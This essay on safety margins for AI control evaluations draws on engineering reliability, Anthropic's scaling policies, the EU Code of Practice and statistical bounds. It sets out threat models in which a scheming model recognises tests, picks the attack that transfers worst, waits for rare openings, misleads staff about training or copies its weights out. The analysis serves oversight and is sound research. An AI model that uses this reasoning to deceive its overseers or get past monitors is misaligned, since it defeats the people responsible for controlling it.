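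Feynman thought the spirit of the original rule was to run engines for only half as long as the samples that failed early, which meant a limit of about 690 seconds, or 550 if the crack formed just after the last clean inspection. But he says it was important to keep the number high, because Challenger was due to finish its flight with an engine very close to the limit. NASA eventually counted only a broken blade as a failure, and by that definition no engine had failed. Feynman accepted that this might be safe if staff inspected the blades between flights, but he questioned how well anyone knew that cracks always grew slowly enough.

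### Margins and ways of failing

Feynman's best-known objection concerned the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded a seal by one-third of its radius. In an experiment, a seal had not failed until engineers cut it one full radius deep. Officials concluded that they had "a safety factor of three".

He compared the seal to a bridge. Engineers might design a bridge to withstand three times its expected load, to allow for heavier traffic or flaws in the steel. If a beam cracks one-third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. The designers didn't expect any cracks, just as the seals weren't supposed to erode, so they don't understand what is causing this one or how far it might go next time.

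NASA had a formula for predicting the erosion, but the engineers had fitted it to data rather than derived it from an understanding of the process. Some data points were twice as high as the formula predicted. A safety factor of three leaves little room above a twofold error, and the formula's error was only one of several uncertainties.

A safety margin is therefore meaningful only for a known way of failing. Dividing the fatal depth by the observed depth is useful only if engineers know why the erosion happens and how much it can vary.

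Developers could make the same mistake with AI safeguards. Suppose a developer uses three monitors one after another and expects the first to catch every attack. In a test, the first monitor misses an attack and the second catches it. The developer might claim a safety factor of three, since the attack got past only one of the three monitors. But until the developer knows why the first monitor failed, it can't tell whether the other two share the weakness. If it had expected the first monitor to miss one attack in ten, and had evidence that the others fail for unrelated reasons, the same result would be much less worrying.

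### The design basis

The developers of control evaluations borrow the idea of a design basis from reliability engineering to deal with differences between the test and real use. In their example, the manufacturer of a lift states a maximum load and has to show that the lift is safe at every load up to it. The owner then has to keep the load within that limit.

For a control evaluation, the blue team states the conditions under which its safeguards work, and the evaluators test the most pessimistic of them. If real use goes outside those conditions, the developer runs a new evaluation. The conditions can cover people as well as machines. For example, a company might require its safeguards to withstand up to five long-serving, mid-level employees working with a foreign state.

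Suppose reviewers can read 200 alerts a day and a monitor raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless tasks. The design basis could allow up to 20,000 tasks a day, and the evaluators would run the test at that level. If the workload grew to 30,000 tasks a day, the monitor would raise about 300 false alarms and the reviewers would have to leave 100 alerts unread, so the original test result would no longer apply.

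A lift is easy to test under its worst conditions because more weight is always worse. The worst conditions for AI safeguards can be much harder to find. A heavy workload may exhaust reviewers, but a very light one might lead them to stop paying attention. Conditions can also interact, so the safeguards won't necessarily do worst when every condition is at its harshest setting. Ten conditions with two settings each give 1,024 combinations.

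Evaluators cannot list every possible change in conditions in advance. One proposal is to build a plausible change into the test without telling the red team or the blue team. This shows how well the safeguards work when conditions change unexpectedly, but it covers only changes that the evaluators thought of.

The developer also has to notice when real use leaves the range. Some safeguards depend on made-up tasks that the model can't tell from real ones. The developer can keep measuring how realistic those tasks are and, if they become too easy to recognise, stop, adjust the safeguards and repeat part of the evaluation. But a model may break a condition by itself, unlike lift passengers, who don't usually try to overload the lift. A design basis that assumed isolated agents would have stopped applying to OpenAI's agents in July 2026, when they found a way to leave each other messages.

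### Retesting as a model improves

Training changes the model, so a control evaluation of today's model may be weak evidence about next year's. The developers of control evaluations suggest running a full evaluation at roughly every fourfold increase in effective training compute, which accounts for both the computation used in training and improvements in method. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defines a K-fold increase as the gain in performance that a developer would get by multiplying the original model's training compute by K.

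Each full evaluation has to be conservative enough to cover any improvement in capabilities before the next one. The developer could show that the model isn't close to getting past the safeguards, or that it would fail even with some additional affordances. It could also start with models it trusts and use them to check that its safeguards can resist slightly stronger ones. Once it has made those stronger models safe to use, it can use them to help test the next generation.

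Between full evaluations, the developer could run quick checks, perhaps at every 1.25-fold increase in effective compute. Six of these fit before the next full evaluation, since 1.25⁶ is about 3.8. The checks use tasks on which scores tend to rise along with dangerous ability. If scores jump more than the developer expected, it would pause training and run a full evaluation, so it doesn't need to know which score would be dangerous.

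This plan assumes that dangerous ability increases fairly smoothly. With the checks, this only has to hold over a 1.25-fold increase rather than a fourfold one, but they also assume that scores on tasks that take few resources to run track the ability to attack.

Smooth progress on those tasks can still use up a safety margin. Suppose an attack has ten independent steps, and the model's chance of completing each step rises from 70% to 90% over a fourfold increase in compute. If that rise is spread evenly over six interim checks, each check shows an improvement of about 3 percentage points, so none looks surprising. But the chance of completing the whole attack rises from 3% (0.7¹⁰) to 35% (0.9¹⁰). The full evaluation at the start would have to allow for this rise, because the interim checks only detect departures from what the developer expected.

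The developer also has to enforce the interval between evaluations, and a scheming model might try to undermine this by misleading staff about how much training has taken place since the last full test.

### Anthropic's safety buffer

The developers of control evaluations describe this as the same approach as the safety buffer in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. That policy, first published in September 2023, was a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models, such as help with biological weapons. The buffer was a margin in ability, so Anthropic would act before a model reached a dangerous level, leaving room for the model to improve between tests.

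In October 2024 Anthropic replaced its prespecified tests with a requirement to argue that each model was sufficiently far from the dangerous level, partly because predefined tests might miss emerging risks. It would also run a thorough assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or after six months, instead of three, of improvements made after the main training. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post about the change, quotes the company's explanation that the three-month interval had forced teams to prioritise frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods.

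So the schedule influenced the interval, though for a better reason than at NASA. A rushed test can underestimate a model's ability and use up the margin that more frequent testing was meant to protect. The post's writer thought six months was fine for now, but expected to be uncomfortable relying on an old test and a buffer once models were closer to being dangerous and progress was faster. Testing every final model before release would avoid relying on them, but the writer noted that it could delay releases and encourage companies to rush the tests.

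By version 2.2, in May 2025, the policy had numbers for when to test a model but none for how far below a dangerous level the model had to be. Anthropic required evidence that the model was unlikely to reach that level without surprising advances in widely available ways of improving a finished model. It included some margin for improvements that customers or thieves might make in the months after testing, but admitted that these were very hard to estimate. Its forecasts of how much models would improve before the next test were informal. If a model was just below the dangerous level, Anthropic could choose to increase its training by less than another factor of four. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was far enough below the dangerous level, it would act as though the model had already reached it.

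The fourfold figure was thus an interval between tests, and the margin had to be larger. Suppose a model could gain a factor of 4 in effective compute before the next test, improvements after training could add another factor of 2, and the last test underestimated the model by a factor of 1.5. The dangerous level would then have to be at least 4 × 2 × 1.5 = 12 times the measured level. A model measured at one-fifth of the dangerous level would look safe if the margin were only fourfold, but it could pass that level before the next test.

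In a comment on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a member of the company's Alignment Stress-Testing team said that its tests had significantly failed to bring out models' full ability, but that the models were far enough below the dangerous levels that better elicitation was still unlikely to take them past. A large margin can be very useful because the developer doesn't have to measure every error precisely. The same underestimate would matter much more for a model closer to a dangerous level.

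Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect in February 2026, removed the fourfold trigger without putting a numerical buffer in its place. Anthropic instead promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It also promised to publish an analysis when it released a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of deciding that a model it used internally could pose significant additional risks.

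Anthropic said that it couldn't yet specify in detail which tests would show that a model had become dangerous, so its recommendations for the industry ask developers to make a "strong argument" for safety. For example, when AI systems have enough access and ability to plausibly carry out damaging sabotage, a developer should make such an argument that they won't. Anthropic acknowledged that, with this flexibility, companies may disagree widely about what counts as a good assessment. It also said that it couldn't commit to following all the recommendations unless other companies did too.

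It can be reasonable to give up a number that nobody knows how to justify, but an outsider could more easily check whether Anthropic had tested a model after a fourfold increase in compute than whether an argument is strong. The company has tried to make up for this by publishing its reasoning and promising outside review in some cases. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow. It also warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adequate countermeasures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 2026, has the same main sections as version 3.0.

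### The margin in the EU's Code of Practice

Companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) agree to incorporate a safety margin when deciding whether a model's risks are acceptable. They first define levels of risk, mainly by what a model can do, including at least one level that their model hasn't reached. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act.

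The margin has to account for uncertainty about whether the model will improve after the assessment, whether the assessment brought out its full ability, and whether someone will bypass, switch off or subvert the safeguards. These uncertainties cover much of the search gap and the transfer gap, and the possibility of negative slack. The Code doesn't give a figure for the margin and only requires it to be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk.

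A company can therefore choose a large or small margin. It may also find the size hard to express, because the Code allows estimates in words, such as a risk score of "moderate", and a numerical margin such as 6 percentage points can't be applied to them.

Its disclosure rules are more demanding. Before releasing a model, or slightly later in some cases, a signatory has to send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies the decision, details the margin, and describes the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would stop holding. These conditions work much like a design basis, because the signatory has to update the report if one of them occurs. It also has to update the report if the model's abilities change materially, or if new evidence seriously undermines the claim that test results carry over to real use.

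For its most capable models, the company must provide an update at least every six months, with a few exceptions, such as when it is about to release a more capable model. It also runs lighter tests at trigger points, which it can define by time, training compute or what the model has access to. This resembles the combination of full evaluations and lighter checks, but the European Commission let the company decide how far apart to space the lighter tests.

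Under the Code, the margin should also reflect the historical accuracy of similar assessments. A developer could therefore base its margin on measured errors instead of convention. For example, it could retest 20 older models with the best current methods and compare the results with its original assessments. If 19 of the originals were too low by a factor of 1.5 or less, and one by a factor of 5, the developer would have some evidence for choosing a margin, including that a margin of 1.5 would have been too small in one of the 20 cases. How well this evidence supports a margin for the next model is a statistical question.

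### How long a capability margin lasts

A margin in ability shrinks as developers build better models. METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task, in terms of how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. It also reports a stricter version for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. If the horizon doubles every D months, a margin by a factor of k lasts

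T = D × log₂(k)

so a fourfold margin lasts for two doublings.

Estimates of the doubling time D have fallen. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put it at 89 days since 2024, compared with about 196 days since 2019. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) gave a doubling time of about four months for METR's 80% horizon.

| Margin in task length | Doublings | Lifetime if the horizon doubles every 4 months | Lifetime if it doubles every 89 days |
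|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25-fold | 0.3 | 1.3 months | 0.9 months |
| 2-fold | 1 | 4 months | 2.9 months |
| 4-fold | 2 | 8 months | 5.8 months |
| 10-fold | 3.3 | 13.3 months | 9.7 months |

At the older doubling time of 196 days, a fourfold margin would have lasted about 13 months, so a developer that tested every six months would have had plenty of margin left at each test. At a four-month doubling time, only a factor of 1.4 would remain after six months. At 89 days, the margin would run out about five days before the next test. The developer also needs time to run the test and act on the results. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic aimed to finish its assessments within about a month.

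Increasing the margin gains little time relative to the burden it places on the developer. Raising it from fourfold to tenfold adds 5.3 months at a four-month doubling time and 3.9 months at an 89-day one, but the developer would have to treat much weaker models as potentially dangerous.

These lifetimes apply to the best available models. A deployed model that doesn't change keeps its margin, although better tools or further training may use it up. The table doesn't apply to a fourfold margin in effective compute, because a fourfold increase in compute doesn't necessarily make the time horizon four times as long. The trend describes ability at ordinary tasks, mostly in software, and a model's ability to get past safeguards could increase faster or slower.

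Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used something close to a margin in task length. To rule out that a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic considered it enough to show that the model couldn't yet do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. That range covers two doublings in task length, and if progress followed METR's trend, models would go from doing the two-hour tasks to doing the eight-hour ones in only six to eight months.

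Measurement error can shorten the warning further. METR reported in March 2026 that a correction to its method had lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. An underestimate of that size would shorten the warning by about a third of a doubling, or roughly a month.

A more serious problem is that the best models have reached the limit of what the test can measure. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, updated in May 2026, METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. A developer with a fourfold margin must be able to tell when a model reaches a quarter of the dangerous horizon. With METR's tasks, it can do this reliably only if it sets the dangerous horizon at 64 hours or less. If it sets that horizon at 160 hours, about a month of work for a person, the margin starts at 40 hours, and the developer can't reliably tell whether a model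 has already reached that point.

### Control when the buffer is small

A large gap between what models can do and what an attack would require can hide weaknesses in a control evaluation. Joshua Clymer, who sketched a safety case for control with Shlegeris and the UK's AI Security Institute, warns about this in Redwood Research's *Takeaways from sketching a control safety case*. He thinks that control "might not justify high confidence in safety" once this gap shrinks, and that it had seemed to offer robust safety arguments mostly because the models of the time were "toddler programmers".

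Evaluators have to make assumptions at every step of a control evaluation, and he doesn't think experiments can settle all of them. For example, a model might carry out a strategy over a period too long for any test to simulate, in which case the test tasks could be useless. He had once imagined that an evaluation could take a red team and a set of safeguards and produce a reliable limit on risk, but he changed his mind after working through the details.

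Suppose the tests underestimate a model's time horizon by a factor of three, and an attack would require a horizon of 30 hours. If the measured horizon is one hour, the true one is three hours, which is still well short of 30. If the measured horizon is 12 hours, the true one is 36, and the model can carry out the attack. The margin was large enough to cover the error in the first case but not in the second, even though the evaluators may have been equally careful and made the same judgement calls in both.

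If the buffer shrinks as Clymer warns, good safeguards might still stop a model that is capable of planning and carrying out an attack. But safety then depends on the measured success rate of attacks and on whatever the test might have missed, because the developer can no longer rely on the model being unable to attack. Clymer expects to be very uncertain about how robust control measures are once AI systems match the most talented people and work much faster.

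Developers may be able to recover some of the margin by limiting how a model can use its abilities. Redwood Research's post recommends restricting communication between AI systems, dividing up their work, resetting them regularly and monitoring what they write down. Much of the appeal of control depends on such systems having little time to pursue a plan. If an attack takes 40 hours of uninterrupted human-level work and the safeguards limit each copy to 10, the developer has a fourfold margin even against a model that could otherwise complete the attack. The limit has to apply to the amount of work rather than the elapsed time, because a model that works 30 times as fast as a person could do those 40 hours of work in 80 minutes.

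## When the needed margin can be calculated

A developer can sometimes calculate the margin it needs instead of guessing. If the attack is fixed and the developer knows how real use differs from the test, it can use statistics to bound how far the attack's true success rate exceeds the measured rate.

Suppose a red team settles on one attack and runs it in 3,000 independent episodes, and it fails every time, so the measured success rate m is 0%. The rates in this example are per attempt, so the developer still has to convert them into a risk over a period of use.

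### Sampling error

If the attack succeeds with probability p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ ln 20 / n ≈ 3/n

With n = 3,000, the bound is 0.1%, so the sampling error e is 0.1 percentage points. One success would have raised the bound to about 0.16%. The rule requires a very large number of runs when the acceptable rate is very low. Ray and Thakkar (2026) calculate in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* that supporting a failure rate of one in a billion would take three billion runs without a failure.

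The episodes have to be independent. If the 3,000 episodes are 30 tasks repeated 100 times each, and whether the attack works depends only on the task, the developer has only 30 independent observations, and the bound rises to about 10%. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that, in the worst case, ignoring even slight correlations between failures can lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

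The developer also has to choose the number of episodes before it sees any results. If it instead keeps testing until it has 3,000 clean episodes in a row, it will eventually get them, whatever the true rate. If the attack succeeds 0.1% of the time, this takes about 19,000 episodes on average, and a report that mentions only the last 3,000 would look excellent. Ray and Thakkar avoid this problem with a confidence sequence. This is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that all contain the true rate at once with the stated confidence. The developer can then check the results as often as it likes and stop at any time.

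Testing several attacks doesn't require a larger margin, as long as the judge uses the highest of their upper bounds. If 20 fixed attacks each fail in all 3,000 trials, the 0.1% bound also holds for whichever is truly the best, because the test of that attack had the same 95% chance of giving a valid bound. The bound doesn't hold for an attack the red team never tried.

### From the test to real use

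The 0.1% bound applies to situations drawn in the same way as those in the test. Let P(x) be the probability of situation x in the test, Q(x) its probability in real use, and s(x) the attack's success rate in that situation. If no situation is more than W times as likely in use as in the test, then

rate in use = Σ Q(x)s(x) ≤ W × Σ P(x)s(x) = W × rate in the test

For example, suppose 10% of test episodes give the model internet access, but half of real tasks do. Internet access is then five times as common in use, so W = 5 and the bound rises from 0.1% to 0.5%. The 300 test episodes with internet access support a bound of only 3/300, or 1%, when considered separately. Half of real tasks have internet access, so the overall bound is again 0.5% in the worst case, where all the successes occur in the part of the distribution that the developer tested least.

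This method can't handle a situation that occurs in use but never in the test, because W is then infinite. The developer can instead use the total variation distance, TV, which is the most by which the test and real use can differ in how often any set of situations occurs. Since a success rate always lies between 0 and 1,

rate in use ≤ rate in the test + TV

If 2% of real tasks are of a completely new kind and the rest match the test, TV is 2% and the bound is 2.1%. In the internet example, TV is 40%, which would give a useless bound of 40.1%. The developer can also combine the methods. If 1% of real tasks are new and the others are at most five times as common as in the test, the bound is 1% + 5 × 0.1% = 1.5%.

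With W = 5, the developer can get back to 0.1% by running 15,000 clean episodes instead of 3,000. Running more episodes can't reduce the 2 points that come from new situations, because the test doesn't contain those situations.

A developer that already has test results can re-weight them instead of starting again. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes doing this for AI systems by dividing the test cases into classes and comparing each class's share of the test with its modelled share of real use. Because real use can change, *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) combines testing with monitoring of how people use the software, and updates the upper bound on risk when the pattern changes. In the example, if internet access rose from half of real tasks to 80%, the bound would rise from 0.5% to 0.8%. The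 developer would then need 480 clean episodes with internet access, instead of 300, to bring it back to 0.5%.

Both formulas assume that s(x) is the same in the test as in use. The description of a situation therefore has to include everything that affects whether the attack works, such as how tired the reviewers are. If the developer classifies situations only by whether the model has internet access, the calculated values of W and TV leave out every other difference between the test and use.

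### From one attempt to a million

Limiting attacks to a 0.1% success rate gives little protection against a model that can try many times. The success rate per attempt has to be about one in 100 million to keep the chance of any success in a million attempts below 1%. By the 3/n rule, showing that the rate is this low takes about 300 million test episodes with no successes.

Importance sampling can reduce this number by concentrating the test on the cases that matter. Suppose an attack is possible only in a situation that arises in one task in 10,000. Nearly all the episodes in a test with ordinary tasks would provide no information about the attack. The developer can instead generate many more tasks that involve the situation and then correct for its rarity. If the attack never succeeds in 30,000 such episodes, its success rate in that situation is at most 0.01%, and its rate over all tasks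 is at most 0.01% × 1/10,000, which is the required one in 100 million. The developer has to know when the attack is possible and how rare that situation is in real use. If the situation is ten times as common as the developer thinks, the true bound is ten times as high.

Ray and Thakkar get a similar saving by proving that part of a program is safe. In their example of a simplified safety monitor, logical analysis shows that a fault can occur only for large inputs, which make up 0.57% of the total. Each test on a large input is then about 176 times as informative as an ordinary test. Nobody can analyse a large language model this way at present, but a firm limit on access could have a similar effect. If a model physically can't reach a network in 99% of its tasks, the developer needs to test for network attacks only in the other 1%.

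In another form of importance sampling, the developer changes the model instead of the tasks. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) studies how often safety-trained models give harmful answers to harmful requests. For one model with 8 billion parameters, the most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of 313 requests, but 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer when the model was sampled 10,000 times on each.

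To estimate how often a model gives harmful answers when such answers are rare, one method alters the model's internal activity to make them more common, then weights each one by how much less likely the original model was to give it. For example, suppose 100 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, and each is 2,000 times as likely as in the original. The original model's estimated rate of harmful answers is then 100/500 × 1/2,000, or 0.01%. Across the reported tests, the method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

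The altered model must be able to produce every harmful answer that the original can. Angell and colleagues ensure this, for example by mixing in some of the original model's behaviour. Even so, if the alteration makes one kind of harm common and leaves another as rare as before, 500 samples will probably contain none of the second kind, and the estimate will usually be too low. Ray and Thakkar also note that importance sampling needs a further calculation to turn the estimate into a guaranteed upper bound, which is possible if the weights can't become arbitrarily large.

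The biggest savings come from modelling the whole interaction between the model and its safeguards. The calculation of 300 million episodes treats all million attempts as if they would go ahead, but a developer would probably stop using a model it had caught attacking. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s, gets the model caught with probability c, and otherwise fails unnoticed. The chance that the model succeeds before the safeguards catch it is at most

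s / (s + c)

With s = 0.1% and c = 20%, this is 0.5%, however many attempts the model makes. The 3,000 clean episodes are then enough, provided that the developer actually shuts the model down and the attempts come one at a time. About 700 copies joined the Hugging Face attack. If that many attack at once, the chance that at least one succeeds is 50%. The red team must also look for the attack with the highest ratio of s to c, which may not be the one with the highest s. A subtler attack that succeeds only 0.05% of the time, but is caught only 1% of the time, would beat the safeguards in 4.8% of cases.

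A developer can also split a long attack into steps and test each one separately, starting every episode as if the earlier steps had succeeded. Suppose an attack has to get past four barriers. If the developer runs about 440 episodes at each barrier without a success, they can conclude with 95% confidence overall that each step's success rate is at most 1% and the whole attack's is at most one in 100 million. This takes roughly 1,750 episodes, compared with 300 million to test the whole attack directly. But the result depends on the test reproducing the state that the earlier steps would leave behind. If one weakness, such as a stolen administrator password, defeats all four barriers, the attack's true success rate could be as high as 1%, a million times the calculated limit.

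### When the model chooses the attack

The transfer gap, t, is defined for the worst attack the model could choose, but the calculations above are most convincing for an attack chosen in advance. A hostile model can look for the attack whose success rate differs most between the test and real use, so the gap could still be large even if attacks usually transfer well.

Suppose a developer measures how often 20 attacks succeed, first in a test and then in a realistic trial. Nineteen succeed 0.1% of the time in both, and one rises from 0.1% to 10%. The average gap is about half a percentage point, but the gap that matters is 9.9 points because the model can choose the attack that improved.

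In principle, the bounds from W and TV avoid this problem because they hold for every attack, but only if the developer compares the test and real use in all the detail that an attack could depend on. The total variation distance also limits how well a model can recognise a test. If an observer sees one situation, equally likely to come from the test or from real use, the best possible observer guesses its source correctly with probability (1 + TV)/2. With a TV of 2%, no observer can do better than 51%. If a model guesses right 90% of the time, TV is at least 80%, and the bound in the example is at least 80.1%.

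That doesn't mean the attack succeeds 80% of the time. The model may recognise the test from details that have no effect on the safeguards, such as unrealistic names in a file. Those details matter little when the red team makes the model attack anyway. The dangerous details are the ones that do affect the safeguards, such as an old software version that the company uses but left out of the test. A developer can train a classifier to find differences between test inputs and real ones, but the classifier may miss some.

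Domain adaptation theory, the study of how well a learned rule works on data from a new source, offers a less demanding bound. In place of TV, it uses the largest difference between the test and real use in how often any two rules from a limited family disagree. For a monitor, the bound has the form

error in use ≤ error in the test + difference + λ

where λ is the lowest combined error, in the test and in use, that any single rule in the family could achieve. The developer can estimate the difference from unlabelled examples, and it is often smaller than TV because it ignores details that no rule in the family uses. But the developer needs correctly labelled examples from real use to measure λ. For a scheming model, those would have to include the attacks it would make in real use, which the developer hopes never to see. The bound also assumes a fixed source of data, and a hostile model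 could change its attacks in response to the monitor.

Researchers can also learn about transfer by measuring it across many known changes. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) did this in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* for reward models, which judge which of two answers follows an instruction better. For each of 69 shifts, they trained a model on one kind of instruction and tested it on another. Some models transferred well. One trained to judge Python programming answers was right on 84% of US history questions, where guessing would have given 50%.

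The researchers then built examples to reveal what the models had learned. The models often failed when, for instance, an instruction mentioned a $100 reward for disobeying it. They failed partly because they favoured text to which the underlying language model assigned a high probability. Good answers usually have a high probability too, so the mistake had little effect on ordinary questions. On six of the 15 hardest shifts, even the best methods did about as badly as guessing, or worse.

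These models date from 2023, so their exact scores are little evidence about current ones. The method is still useful, because picking the hardest shifts is closer to what a hostile model would do than averaging over all 69. It doesn't fully substitute for a hostile model, which could find a harder shift than any the researchers thought of. More recently, Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A developer that sorted its test cases by topic would put both wordings in the same class and miss the difference.

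### Using evidence from before the test

The 3/n rule does not use anything the developer knew before the test. Conservative Bayesian inference, a method from software reliability, can use that knowledge even when it is imprecise. The assessor gives only the probabilities that the failure rate falls within a few ranges, such as a 90% chance that it is below some target. The method then uses the least favourable prior distribution that fits those probabilities.

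Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, use it to find the lowest possible probability that software will handle its next m demands without failure, after handling k demands. When there have been no failures, the assessor has to minimise

Σ pᵢ(1 − xᵢ)ᵐ⁺ᵏ / Σ pᵢ(1 − xᵢ)ᵏ

Here pᵢ is the probability the assessor gave to range i, and xᵢ is a failure rate within that range. The least favourable prior puts all of each range's probability on a single rate.

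For example, suppose an assessor is 90% confident, before any testing, that an attack succeeds at most once in 100 million attempts. After 3,000 clean episodes, the worst-case chance that a further million attempts all fail is about 89%, hardly better than before the test. The least favourable prior puts the remaining 10% on a success rate of about six in a million. At that rate, the attack would almost never succeed in 3,000 episodes but would almost certainly succeed at least once in a million attempts. After a million clean episodes, the worst-case chance rises to 96%. The 3/n rule alone would guarantee only about 5%, because the test result would still be consistent with a success rate of three in a million.

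Most of that improvement comes from the initial 90% confidence. For safety-critical software, Salako and Muhammad suggest supporting such confidence with evidence such as detailed analysis of the code, the quality of the development process, and successful operation elsewhere. A developer might have comparable evidence for a simple safeguard, such as a network block whose code engineers have checked. It is harder to see what could justify 90% confidence that a monitor misses at most one attack in 100 million, particularly if the attacker might use methods that no human has tried.

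The authors also say that this conservatism is "relative, not absolute". The least favourable prior for one claim may not be the least favourable for another, so a developer can't use the same cautious prior for every calculation. They add that small departures from independence between demands can significantly affect the result. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the approach to tests that may be correlated, and *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) covers assessors who aren't sure which types of failure occurred. An evaluator of a control test could be similarly unsure whether an attack did any harm if the records are unclear.

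Ordinary use of the model without failures doesn't count as evidence here. The calculation assumes every demand has the same chance of failure, but a scheming model may work honestly a million times and attack on the next task. Forced attacks in a control evaluation fit the calculation better, though they are evidence only about the attacks tested.

### Forecasting the rare cases

An average success rate of 0.1% could mean that an attack has a small chance of working in every situation, or that it always works in one situation in a thousand. The second case is much more dangerous if the model can recognise that situation and wait for it. A developer that can't test every situation may be able to forecast how bad the worst ones are.

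Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a method for this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each prompt, they measure the probability p that the model's answer shows an unwanted behaviour. They convert p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of how rare such scores are. Extending the line gives a forecast of the highest scores among a larger number of prompts.

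The risk from the worst prompt can rise very quickly as the number of prompts grows. Suppose the highest p is about one in nine million among 100 prompts and one in 3,000 among 1,000 prompts, so that −ln p halves from 16 to 8. If it halves again with the next tenfold increase, the highest p among 10,000 prompts will be nearly 2%.

Jones and colleagues tested this on prompts asking for dangerous chemical or biological information. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, the predicted risk from the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. But across all the misuse settings, it underestimated the risk from the worst prompt 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. A developer that needs an upper bound would therefore have to add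 a margin, and could use the size of past errors to choose it.

A red team could use the same idea by measuring an attack's success rate in each of 1,000 situations and forecasting the highest rate among 100,000. That would estimate what a model could achieve by waiting for its best opportunity. But Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts come from the same distribution as real ones, and they did not study shifts between the two. They checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, and their simulated attackers did not adapt to the model. The forecast therefore helps account for the larger scale of real use, but not for a model that finds a new kind of attack.

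### A margin certified by observation

Robotics has an example of a margin that a system can calculate while it is running. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) considers a robot that uses an imperfect model of its own motion to avoid obstacles. At each step the robot may end up closer to an obstacle than predicted, so it keeps a margin. A small margin might be unsafe, but a large one slows the robot.

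The robot starts with a large margin that its designers know to be safe, and collects evidence about smaller ones. For each smaller margin, it tests the hypothesis that the prediction error exceeds the margin at least 10% of the time. The evidence against this hypothesis starts at 1. The robot multiplies it by 1.05 after each step in which the error stays within the margin, and by 0.55 after each step in which it doesn't. The robot certifies the margin when the evidence reaches 20, which takes 62 steps if the error never exceeds the margin (1.05⁶² ≈ 20.6).

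This evidence is called an e-value, and it works like the winnings from a bet. If the true failure rate is 10%, each step multiplies the evidence by 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1 on average. If the rate is higher, the average is below 1. A gambler who starts with 1 unit and has no advantage has at most a 1/20 chance of ever reaching 20 units, however long the game lasts. The robot therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever certifying a margin that has been inadequate throughout, even though it checks the result at every step.

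With a fixed number of observations, 29 clean steps would have been enough. The robot needs 62 because its bet is cautious, which lets it recover from a failure. A bolder bet could also reach 20 in 29 clean steps, but a single failure would reduce the evidence to zero. With the cautious bet, 13 clean steps make up for one failure. In the control example, the same bet would need about 6,000 clean episodes to certify a rate of 0.1%, instead of 3,000.

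A certificate shows only that the risk was below 10% at some point while the test was running, and the risk may have risen since. Trakas and colleagues therefore let the robot use a certified margin only if they can bound the rise. If the limit is 12%, the robot can use the margin only while the possible rise is no more than 2 percentage points. They calculate the possible rise from how far the robot's position and commands have changed and from a bound on changes in outside disturbances. If no certified margin qualifies, the robot returns to the large margin.

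The quality of this bound largely determines how useful the certificates are. In one set of simulated runs through a maze, a loose bound left the average margin at 97% of the safe fallback, so the robot gained almost nothing. A more detailed bound that accounted for nearby obstacles reduced the average margin to 52% and the average journey from 54.4 seconds to 51.3. Neither version exceeded the risk limit in any of 200 runs, so by the 3/n rule the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of exceeding it is 1.5%. Two other methods, designed to keep failures near the limit only on average over time, exceeded it at some point in 99.5% and 65.5% of runs.

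A control evaluation can easily supply the clean observations, because the red team can run thousands of attacks and the testers can check whether each one worked. During real use, the robot keeps learning because it can measure its prediction error at every step, but a developer can't measure the error for attacks that the model hasn't attempted or that nobody noticed. The developer would have to keep running red-team attacks alongside real use and show that they still resemble what the model could do.

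The developer may also have a safe fallback, such as switching to a weaker model that it trusts or stopping work altogether. This works if the developer can switch before serious harm occurs. The robot can choose a larger margin at its next step, but a developer can't get back a model's parameters after someone has copied them to an outside computer.

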